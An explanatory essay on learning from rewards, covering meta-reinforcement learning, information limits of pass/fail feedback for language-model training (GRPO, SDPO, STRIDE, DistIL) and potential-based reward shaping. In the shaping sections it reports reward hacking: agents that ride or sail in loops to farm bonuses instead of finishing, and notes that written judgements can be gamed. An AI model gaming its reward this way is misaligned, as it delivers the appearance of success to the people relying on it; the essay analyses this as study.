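Meta-reinforcement learning searches for a good learner by trial and error. An outer program repeatedly picks a world, runs an agent in it for a lifetime, and adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the total reward such agents collect. These parameters can stay fixed during each lifetime. The agent then learns through its memory, such as the information a recurrent neural network passes from each step to the next.

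Suppose the outer program trains such a network on many 100-pull lives, and the unknown arm gives reward in 30% of them. If training works, the network will learn to try that arm once and act on the result. If the arm gives reward in only one life in a thousand, the network will learn to avoid it. The network never has to store a prior explicitly, because training on this mix of worlds has the same effect. Lidayan and colleagues describe the aim of meta-reinforcement learning as finding a learner that is Bayes-optimal for the worlds it will encounter.

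An early example is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. They trained a recurrent network that received its previous action and reward as inputs and kept its memory between episodes of the same task. On bandit problems, it did about as well as algorithms that theorists had designed for them. In 2023, DeepMind applied a similar idea on a much larger scale with AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA could adapt to new tasks about as quickly as human players.

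Language models can do something similar without this kind of training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved as these accumulated. The only feedback was a number, but the model could draw on a great deal of knowledge from its original training to guess why one answer had scored better than another. Bad answers also did little harm, since the model always got another try.

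### Inheriting a learning rule

Another approach is to pass on the rule by which an agent corrects itself. In Q-learning, a person wrote this rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) reports that a program learned such a rule entirely from toy environments, and that the rule could also train agents to play Atari games with "non-trivial performance". In learning the rule, the program also found its own substitute for value functions.

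Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise a much larger project, which they published in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, works as follows:

1. A neural network called the meta-network starts with random parameters. It reads an agent's rewards and predictions, and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions.
2. Many agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment, and all of them use this meta-network.
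3. The program measures how well the agents perform and works out how to change the meta-network so that future agents will do better.
4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in other environments.

The agents also make some predictions that have no predefined meaning, so the meta-network can learn what to use them for. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions contained useful information about the near future, such as whether a large reward was coming.

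Oh and colleagues discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They then tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and added those to the training set to produce Disco103. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and performed well in environments not used to discover it, such as the dungeon game NetHack.

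The reward in these experiments is still a single number, but the agent becomes better at learning from it. This improvement depends on a huge amount of earlier experience. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of play, and finding Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU cores 60 hours. The new agents don't learn quickly by human standards, either. Agents in the discovery process had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps spread over many games, though these are lifetimes only in a loose sense because the games restart.

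Gaspard also tested Disco103 on small agents with much less experience. Five new agents learned each of six games for 4 million steps, and Gaspard compared them with agents that used DQN, a well-known version of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Two other rules took part. One was a meta-network with random parameters. The other, GREMLIN, was a rule that Gaspard had trained on 16 artificial games, whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. The average scores were:

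| Game | Random rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did best on four games and Disco103 on two. This doesn't refute the DeepMind results, because Gaspard's agents were much smaller, had far fewer steps, and read numbers describing the game instead of seeing the screen. But it suggests that even a rule learned with a great deal of compute has no general advantage under conditions unlike those in which it developed.

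GREMLIN beat the random rule on all six games, although it had never encountered anything designed by a person. It trained for about 225 million steps, a tiny fraction of DiscoRL's total. But its results were erratic. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

GREMLIN's slow progress on Acrobot may be due to how it was trained. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a jointed arm up to a certain height, and it loses a point at every step until it succeeds. After 500,000 steps, the agents using GREMLIN almost always failed, whereas those using DQN had nearly reached their final score. GREMLIN's training games lasted only 128 steps and gave informative rewards throughout, so they may have offered little practice at working towards a distant goal. Gaspard does not settle on this explanation, since the rule may just have needed more training.

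A learned rule may also fail to transfer to other conditions. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that DiscoRL came from agents learning alone in stable environments, and asks what happens when an agent using it has a teammate that is also learning. It is also unclear whether DiscoRL's method is the best way to find such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain that researchers had hardly compared the alternatives.

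As in Li's picture, later agents benefit from the experience of earlier ones. But a meta-trained agent inherits a way of learning instead of a table of Q-values, so it can adapt to a world that none of its predecessors encountered.

### Mistakes that later rewards can't repair

In the two-arm problem, a failed trial uses up one of the agent's pulls. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.3, the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it kills the agent immediately. Trying it is worth 0.3n, compared with 0.6n for the safe arm, so the agent shouldn't try it, no matter how long its life is.

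If the arm gave reward with probability 0.7, trying it would be worth 0.7n. An agent that maximises expected reward would then accept a 30% chance of immediate death. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, note that research on continual learning has almost always used an objective of this kind, which depends only on the average result. But the owner of a single expensive robot might well prefer the safe arm.

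Both calculations assume that the agent knows the arm might be lethal. If it doesn't, the first informative reward arrives too late to use. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) illustrates the problem with a character called Pedro, who needs to know a lot about leaf shapes before he eats a poisonous leaf. Rewards can't have taught him this, because until then they did not depend on what leaves looked like.

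Glukhov's point about the kitchen robot is strongest for mistakes that are too serious to make even once. The robot can learn from breaking a cup, but a reward that arrives after one of these mistakes is too late to prevent it, whether the reward is a single number or something richer.

An agent can sometimes learn from a small mistake to avoid a larger one. A child who hurts herself falling off a chair has some reason to stay away from the edge of a roof, even though she has never fallen off one. But she has to use what she already knows or assumes about the world to connect the roof with the chair, because the pain alone isn't enough to show that they are alike.

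In some worlds, even a perfect learner can't do better than guess. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and the door it goes through locks behind it. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to no reward. If the agent has no information about which is which, no learning algorithm can improve its chances.

### Considering every possible world

A designer who doesn't know the right prior might try to make it as broad as possible. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes this to the extreme, but no computer could carry out the calculations it requires.

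AIXI has one life and a scalar reward. Its prior includes every world that a computer program could simulate, and it favours simple ones. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. At each step, AIXI eliminates the programs that don't fit its history, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward according to the rest.

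The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects the prior. This matters less for an agent that only makes predictions, since enough data will outweigh the difference between two languages. But an agent that acts also determines what data it gets.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that for almost any policy, however foolish, they could construct a language that makes AIXI give most of the weight to worlds where departing from that policy ends all future reward. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, so it never finds out that nothing terrible would have happened if it had departed.

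The two-arm agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it believes there is a 0.999 probability that pulling the unknown arm will end all rewards, including those from the safe arm. Trying the unknown arm is worth only 0.001n, so the agent will never do it, even if the arm is harmless and always pays 1. No lifetime is long enough to justify a trial under this prior, whereas about 1,500 pulls were enough under the earlier 0.001 prior.

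Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal, so this property gives little reason to favor AIXI. They conclude that how well AIXI performs depends on the choice of language.

Their bad languages are contrived, and AIXI might do very well with an ordinary one. But a designer who picks an ordinary language assumes that the real world is fairly simple to describe in it, and AIXI didn't learn that assumption from its rewards.

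### The strong and weak claims again

An agent rewarded with a single number can still learn within its lifetime. In the two-arm problem, it learns all it will ever need to know from one reward of 1 or 0. Even *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which argues for rewards with several parts, grants that an agent doesn't strictly need them to acquire knowledge and learn, though they might make learning more efficient.

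The weak claim is true, and Silver and colleagues accept it. DiscoRL needed billions of steps of earlier experience, language models need their original training, and AIXI needs a suitable programming language. But none of the three required a change in the reward.

The weak claim is still compatible with another kind of message helping the agent. Suppose the unknown arm always gives a reward of 1. An agent with the 0.001 prior and 100 pulls collects 60 from the safe arm, whose rewards will never change its belief about the unknown arm. If somebody it trusted told it what the unknown arm gives, it would collect 100.

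## How much can a learner find out from a score, and how much from an explanation?

In the slot-machine example, the agent learned more from one remark by a trusted source than it could have from any number of rewards from the safe arm. Information theory makes comparisons like this exact by measuring information in bits. An agent gains one bit when it learns the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers it had thought equally likely.

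### Entropy sets a limit

The entropy of a reward measures how uncertain the agent is about it beforehand. If the reward R can take several values r, each with probability p(r), its entropy is

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r).

A reward that is decided by a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a reward that is always 0 has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much an agent learns about one thing by observing another. Let Z be whatever the agent wants to find out, such as the code for a lock. On average, observing the reward reduces its uncertainty about Z by

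I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) = H(R) − H(R | Z).

Here H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the agent knows the reward, and H(R | Z) is the uncertainty about the reward that would remain if it knew Z. The two differences are always equal. Since H(R | Z) can't be less than zero, I(Z; R) can't be more than H(R). So an agent can't get more bits from a reward than the reward's entropy. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses mutual information to count the bits a designer would have to convey to specify a safe goal.)

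A pass/fail verdict therefore gives at most 1 bit per attempt, and it gives that much only if the agent had an even chance of passing. If the chance was 1%, the limit is 0.08 bits, because the agent will nearly always fail and already expects to.

A reward's entropy is only an upper limit on how much the agent can learn from it. A broken judge that awards a random whole number from 1 to 10 produces a reward with 3.3 bits of entropy, but the agent learns nothing from it.

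### A four-digit lock

Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes, from 0000 to 9999, all equally likely. A learner needs log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to identify the right one. How many tries it needs depends on what it receives after each try:

- With pass or fail, a failed try rules out only one code, so the learner needs about 5,000 tries on average.
- With the number of correct digits, the learner can start at 0000 and change the first digit to 1, 2, 3 and so on until the score changes. If the score rises, the new digit is right, and if it falls, the 0 was right. The learner then does the same for the other digits. That takes one try for 0000 and at most nine for each digit, or 37 in all.
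- With a verdict on each digit, the learner can try 0000, then put a 1 in every position that is still wrong, then a 2, and so on. It needs at most 10 tries.

| What the learner receives | Most it can learn from the first try | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.0015 bits | About 5,000 on average |
| Number of correct digits | 1.16 bits | At most 37 |
| Verdict on each digit | 1.88 bits | At most 10 |

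The number of correct digits is still a single number, but it cuts the worst case from 10,000 tries to 37. Telling the learner whether each of the four digits is correct saves only another 27 tries. So the pass/fail learner is slow mainly because its reward contains so little information, not because the reward is a single number.

A single number could even contain the verdicts on all four digits. Suppose the lock gave a reward of 1011 when the first, third and fourth digits were right. A learner that knew this scheme could tell which digits were right and open the lock within 10 tries. But putting more guidance into the reward can make it a worse measure of success. Here, a code with only the first digit right would score 1000, while a code with the other three right would score 111.

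*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) argues that scalar rewards create an information bottleneck, since two attempts with quite different mistakes can receive the same number. This is true of the rewards designers normally use, which take only a few values, but not of every possible scalar reward, as the 1011 scheme shows.

The learner may also have information that isn't in the reward. Suppose the lock gives a reward only when it opens, but each dial clicks faintly when it is on the right digit. A learner that listens needs at most 10 tries, while one that changes its behaviour only in response to reward still needs about 5,000, although it could have heard the same clicks. The corridor agent wasted its observations in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2023) treats choosing what information to seek and retain as central to designing an agent that learns from little data.

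### Training language models on pass or fail

Many language models now learn partly from pass/fail feedback like the lock's. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Then they often use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. An attempt may be thousands of tokens long, and the model typically receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

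A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The algorithm then makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely. The reward doesn't identify which token caused a failure, so a correct first line of code gets the same penalty as the faulty line after it.

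If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens 92% of the time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the number of attempts needed to estimate even one component of the update reliably is around 1 divided by the success rate, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about a thousand.

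A model that never succeeds can't improve this way. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, trained a model with GRPO on 738 maths problems that were too hard for it to solve even once. The model's scores on five separate maths tests were identical before and after training.

The total information in a training run can be small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Thinking Machines also froze a model with 8 billion parameters, trained only about 3 million added ones, and got results as good as from training the whole model. One would expect this if the model had little to absorb.

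For longer tasks the rate is lower still. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model may get less than one bit of information per million tokens it writes. It adds that such figures are only an upper limit on what the model could learn. The essay *bits per sample* points out that each attempt takes a lot of computing to produce and, for most of training, contains little information, and that these two problems multiply.

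### Why so few bits can be enough

Pass/fail training nevertheless works very well on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, with large gains sometimes appearing within ten steps.

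The essay's explanation has two parts. One is that the few bits are about the right thing. When a model learns to predict text, it gets information from every token, but most of that information has little to do with succeeding at a particular task. A pass/fail verdict is entirely about success. (This is a little too generous to the verdict, since a model can fail because it forgot to put its answer in the required format.)

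The model also needs to change very little, because its earlier training has already taught it language, mathematics and programming. In the lock example, a learner that has narrowed the code down to four candidates needs only 2.5 tries on average, even if it is told only whether each try is right. The essay contrasts the model with older agents that learned Atari games from scratch and needed enormous amounts of play because all their knowledge had to come from the reward.

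This fits the weak claim from Li's argument, that a scalar reward doesn't supply the knowledge an agent needs at the start. It also explains why developers try to give a model some ability at a task before reinforcement learning. The essay has no experiment to separate its two explanations, but the unchanged scores in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment support its claim that the model must be able to succeed sometimes.

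### Learning from an error message

When a program fails a test, the computer usually produces more than a 0. It may report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. GRPO discards this message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that uses it:

1. The model receives a question and writes several answers.
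2. A program checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message. If another answer in the group was correct, the feedback includes that answer too.
3. The same model receives the question again, this time with the feedback. In this role it is called the self-teacher. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it goes through the original one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
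4. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the original ones. It makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability, and less likely if the feedback lowered it.
5. The process repeats with new questions. The aim is for the model to write the better answer without needing the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues set out the advantages for the two methods side by side. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

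GRPO: A = r − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

SDPO: A(w) = log [ π(w | x, f, y) / π(w | x, y) ]

In GRPO, r is the reward for one answer and r₁ to r_G are the rewards for all G answers in the group. In SDPO, w is a possible next token, x is the question, f is the feedback, and y is the part of the answer written so far. The symbol π is the probability the model gives to w. GRPO has one advantage for a whole answer, while SDPO has one for each possible token at each position.

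In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose this feedback lowers the probability the model gives the plus sign from 0.9 to 0.1. The advantage of the plus sign is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. If the feedback raises the probability of a closing bracket in the same place from 0.05 to 0.8, the bracket's advantage is about +2.8. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near 0, so the correct parts of the function stay as they are.

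These probabilities are invented, but Hübotter and colleagues found that the model did locate this mistake, although the feedback didn't include a corrected program.

The self-teacher improves as the model does, but it can change too quickly. When it was always an exact copy of the latest model, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on a programming test never exceeded 36.1%. With a self-teacher that stayed close to the original model, accuracy reached 50.6%.

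### Does the gain come from the words?

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that solved 27.9% of the problems before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers.

Some of this advantage remains without error messages. In other experiments, on science questions and software tool use, the only outside feedback was a numerical reward. SDPO showed the self-teacher a successful answer from the same group, if there was one, which it used to find where a failed answer had gone wrong. SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

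Both methods received the same verdicts in these experiments, so SDPO had no extra information about which answers were right. It learned more from the verdicts by using what the model already knew, such as chemistry, to compare a good answer with a bad one. The entropy bound limits how much a learner can get from the reward, but a learner can get far less than the bound allows.

The gain also varied widely by subject. With Olmo3-7B, another small model, SDPO scored 80.0% in chemistry after five hours of training, while the better of two versions of GRPO scored 57.5%. In biology, SDPO scored 52.8%, below GRPO's 55.8%.

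On the programming problems, SDPO reached 39.9% after 60 training steps with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful answers alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the messages to the successful answers therefore raised the score by 5.7 percentage points, but the messages alone weren't obviously better than ordinary pass/fail training.

Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. A single number per answer was more useful when the model had used the feedback to calculate it.

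Zhang and colleagues compare numerical and written feedback more directly. In their method, STRIDE, one model solves a problem and another checks each step in writing. If the solution fails, the first model starts again from several points up to the first mistake, with the checker's comments in its prompt. Its reward still depends only on whether the final answer is right. They tested STRIDE against TANGO, an earlier method that converts the checker's verdicts into a numerical reward for each step. The checkers in the two methods were about equally accurate.

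| Method | Average on five maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B | Average on five maths tests, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| GRPO, verdict on the final answer only | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| TANGO, a number for each step | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| STRIDE, a written comment on each step | 51.1% | 36.0% |

Qwen gained 9.1 points from replacing one verdict with a number for each step, and another 5.0 from replacing the numbers with words. This is a little like the lock, where most of the improvement was possible with a single number. The pattern doesn't hold for Llama, where both gains were small and the larger one came from the words.

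Unlike TANGO, STRIDE also restarts failed solutions partway through, which could help even without comments. On one test, GRPO scored 74.6%, restarting from several points without comments scored 79.1%, and the full method scored 84.6%. So 4.5 of the 10 points gained over GRPO didn't require comments.

### Learning before the first success

Pass/fail training can't help until the model succeeds once, which is the same problem the corridor agent has. An error message can help sooner, because a crash on line 73 shows that the program ran as far as line 73.

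To test this, Hübotter and colleagues picked nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. They ran SDPO on one problem at a time, updating the model after each small batch of attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping earlier feedback in the unchanged model's prompt. SDPO also solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved, first succeeding on attempt 321.

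For most of the problems in this part of the study, the self-teacher never produced a correct answer at the start, even when given the feedback, so it couldn't have just passed the solutions to the model. It could still judge parts of a failed answer well enough for the model to improve gradually.

This is some of the best evidence that richer feedback can help an agent where a sparse reward can't. It isn't strictly learning within a lifetime, though, because a failed program does no harm and the model can always retry the same problem. The set also included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved, so the results don't show how often SDPO would fail on hard problems in general.

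### Learning from a critic

Song and colleagues studied feedback available during training but not afterwards. A user normally wants a good answer the first time, without having to critique a bad one. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question, a much larger model (Qwen3-235B) wrote a critique, and Llama tried again.

Song and colleagues proposed two ways of learning from this. In self-distillation, Llama learns to give its improved second answers straight away, with more weight on those that beat the average of its first answers. In feedback modelling, it also learns to predict what the critic will write. They compared both methods with two versions of GRPO, one with a single attempt per question and one with two attempts and a critique in between. The scores below are for first answers, without any critique.

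| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

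The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They are small on MATH500, a set of maths problems. On AIME24, a harder maths competition with 30 questions, the best method answered about one more question correctly than GRPO. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques speed up learning most when the test closely resembles the training tasks, as it does for the puzzles.

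Giving the model critiques wasn't enough by itself. Except on Binary Matrix, GRPO with two attempts did no better on first answers than GRPO with one, because the model could get a good reward by using the critique on its second attempt without improving its first.

The content of the critiques did matter. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did considerably worse. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so its critiques could include knowledge the learner lacked. The experiment shows that a learner can benefit from a knowledgeable teacher, but not how well the method would work without one. SDPO's error messages don't have this problem, because they come from running the program.

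### When a better teacher makes the learner worse

Feedback can lead to a worse model even when it makes the self-teacher better than the model. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for the measure SDPO uses of the difference between the two. Their example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1 (excellent), 0.5 (mediocre) and 0 (bad).

Suppose the model and the self-teacher choose these answers with the probabilities in the first two rows below. The self-teacher has the higher expected reward, but it almost never gives the mediocre answer. The last two rows show the effect of a small idealised update of each kind.

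| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.350 |
| Self-teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.505 |
| Model after an SDPO-style update | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.332 |
| Model after moving a tenth of the way to the self-teacher | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.366 |

The SDPO-style update depends on the ratio between the self-teacher's probability for an answer and the model's. For the mediocre answer, the self-teacher's probability is only a fiftieth of the model's, so the update mainly makes that answer less likely. Because the probabilities must sum to one, other answers become more likely, and much of the increase goes to the bad answer.

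Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which moves the model directly towards the self-teacher, as in the last row. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small step of this kind raises the expected reward whenever the self-teacher is better on average. DistIL also accounts for how an early token affects disagreements later in the answer, which SDPO does not.

In practice the difference is modest. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. In science, DistIL's average after five hours of training was about 3 points above SDPO's for both models tested. With Olmo3-7B, however, SDPO did better than DistIL in materials science, and GRPO did slightly better in biology. SDPO was also less stable, and its best-of-16 score in biology fell sharply after about 100 steps.

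Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the 738 maths problems where GRPO had no effect, using a complete correct solution to each problem as feedback, and tested it on the 2025 AIME competition. Whether this feedback helped depended on the learning method. DistIL raised the model's score from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SDPO lowered it slightly to 49.6% and training the model to copy the solutions lowered it to 43.1%.

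### Feedback the learner can't interpret

How much information a learner gets from a message depends on what they already know. If someone says that the lock's code is the year the French Revolution began, a learner who knows the date gets all 13.3 bits and opens the lock on the next try. A learner who has no idea when it happened and can't look it up gets much less.

SDPO depends on this kind of knowledge because the model has to work out what an error message implies about its answer. Hübotter and colleagues therefore expected larger models to benefit more. With the Qwen3 family, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest models, and its advantage grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, from an older family, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

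They also tried averaging the two methods' advantages, with most of the weight on GRPO's. This helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) because it interpreted the feedback unreliably. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the mixture was slightly worse than SDPO alone.

Hübotter and colleagues say that the self-teacher's ability to find mistakes emerges with scale. Their evidence covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters on one programming benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the lead keeps growing in much larger models. A stronger model might make better use of each message, but it might also make fewer mistakes that a message could help fix.

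The feedback also has to be good. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading messages, and a written judgement can be gamed just as a score can. STRIDE limits the damage by rewarding only correct final answers, so a wrong comment mostly wastes an attempt. When Zhang and colleagues used a checker they hadn't trained, the score on their maths test was 75.2%, barely above GRPO's 74.6%.

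An agent that starts with a table of zeros is in a worse position than the smallest of these language models. A report of a division by zero would be an unfamiliar observation to it, and it would have to learn from later rewards how the message related to its actions.

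## Can hints be added to the reward without changing the goal?

An agent that can't interpret an error message can still respond to a numerical reward. A designer who knows something about the task could therefore reward the agent for progress as well as for success. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong.

Suppose the designer of the corridor knows that the agent has to pass through cell 2, and adds a bonus of 0.5 each time it enters that cell. From cell 1, going straight to the food is now worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. But the agent can also step back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, collecting the bonus on every second step:

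0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63

The best policy is now never to eat, and a better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner.

### Going round in circles

Real agents do this too. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When given one bonus that had seemed reasonable, the agent rode in a loop to collect it repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that went in circles in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

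A smaller bonus might be safe, depending on how far away the food is. In the corridor, the agent still prefers the food if the bonus is below 0.19. With the food in cell 40, the limit drops to about 0.004, because food that far away has little value from cell 2. To choose a safe bonus, the designer would have to know roughly how long the task takes, which is often what the agent is supposed to find out.

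Giving the bonus only once prevents the loop but can still make the agent prefer a different route, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. That paper studies reward functions written by language models and does not claim that these functions leave the best policy unchanged.

### Charging for the way back

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how good it is to be there. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

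F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it goes back.

To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra rewards over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. The sum is therefore

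γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is 0 wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the added reward. The agent can't change the state it started from, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy, and their ranking doesn't change. The same argument works from any later state. The optimal Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

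If the potential isn't zero when a run ends, the hints can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a trapdoor beside cell 1 ended the run without food, but the designer had given the state below it a potential of 2. Apart from −Φ(s₀), which is the same either way, falling through would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to an agent in cell 1, against 0.81 for the food. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Marek Grześ with the 2017 remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every run, wherever the agent is.

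A run with no end needs no such rule if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. If a time limit stops the run and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, a small amount remains. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the limit is 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so that amount is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

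Under the theorem, a loop can earn shaping reward, but no more than anything else the agent could do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the claim, sometimes made, that the theorem shows a loop can't earn any. Suppose every cell of the corridor except the last has a potential of −1. An agent that pushes against the left wall forever then gets a shaping reward of 0.1 at every step. An agent that walks from cell 0 to the food gets 0.1 for each of its first three steps and 1 for the fourth. After discounting, both totals are exactly 1.

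The 1999 result also has a converse. If a bonus depends only on the step the agent takes, and must leave the goal unchanged in every possible environment, it has to have this form (apart from a simple rescaling of the reward). For example, the bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 2 was harmless only in a short corridor.

### Turning every step into a verdict

The best potential would seem to be the true value of each state. In the corridor these are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3, with 0 for cell 4, where the run ends. The total rewards, including the food, are then:

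| Cell | Reward for stepping right | Reward for stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.190 |

For example, stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The step onto the food earns +1 for the food and −1 from shaping, for a total of 0. Every other correct step also earns 0, and every mistake earns a penalty equal to the value lost.

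An agent that starts with a table of zeros can learn from this at once. Suppose it always takes the action with the largest entry and breaks ties at random. The first time it steps left from a cell, that entry drops below zero, so it never steps left from that cell again. It reaches the food within 11 steps, instead of an average of 20 without shaping. If the food is in cell 40, and the designer has worked out the values for the longer corridor, the agent needs at most 119 steps instead of an average of 1,640, so it would be sure to find the food in a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

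### The same thing as a different starting table

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003), Wiewiora proved that an agent could get the same benefit without any extra reward. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the ordinary reward, but each of its entries for state s starts at Φ(s). If they have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their tables.

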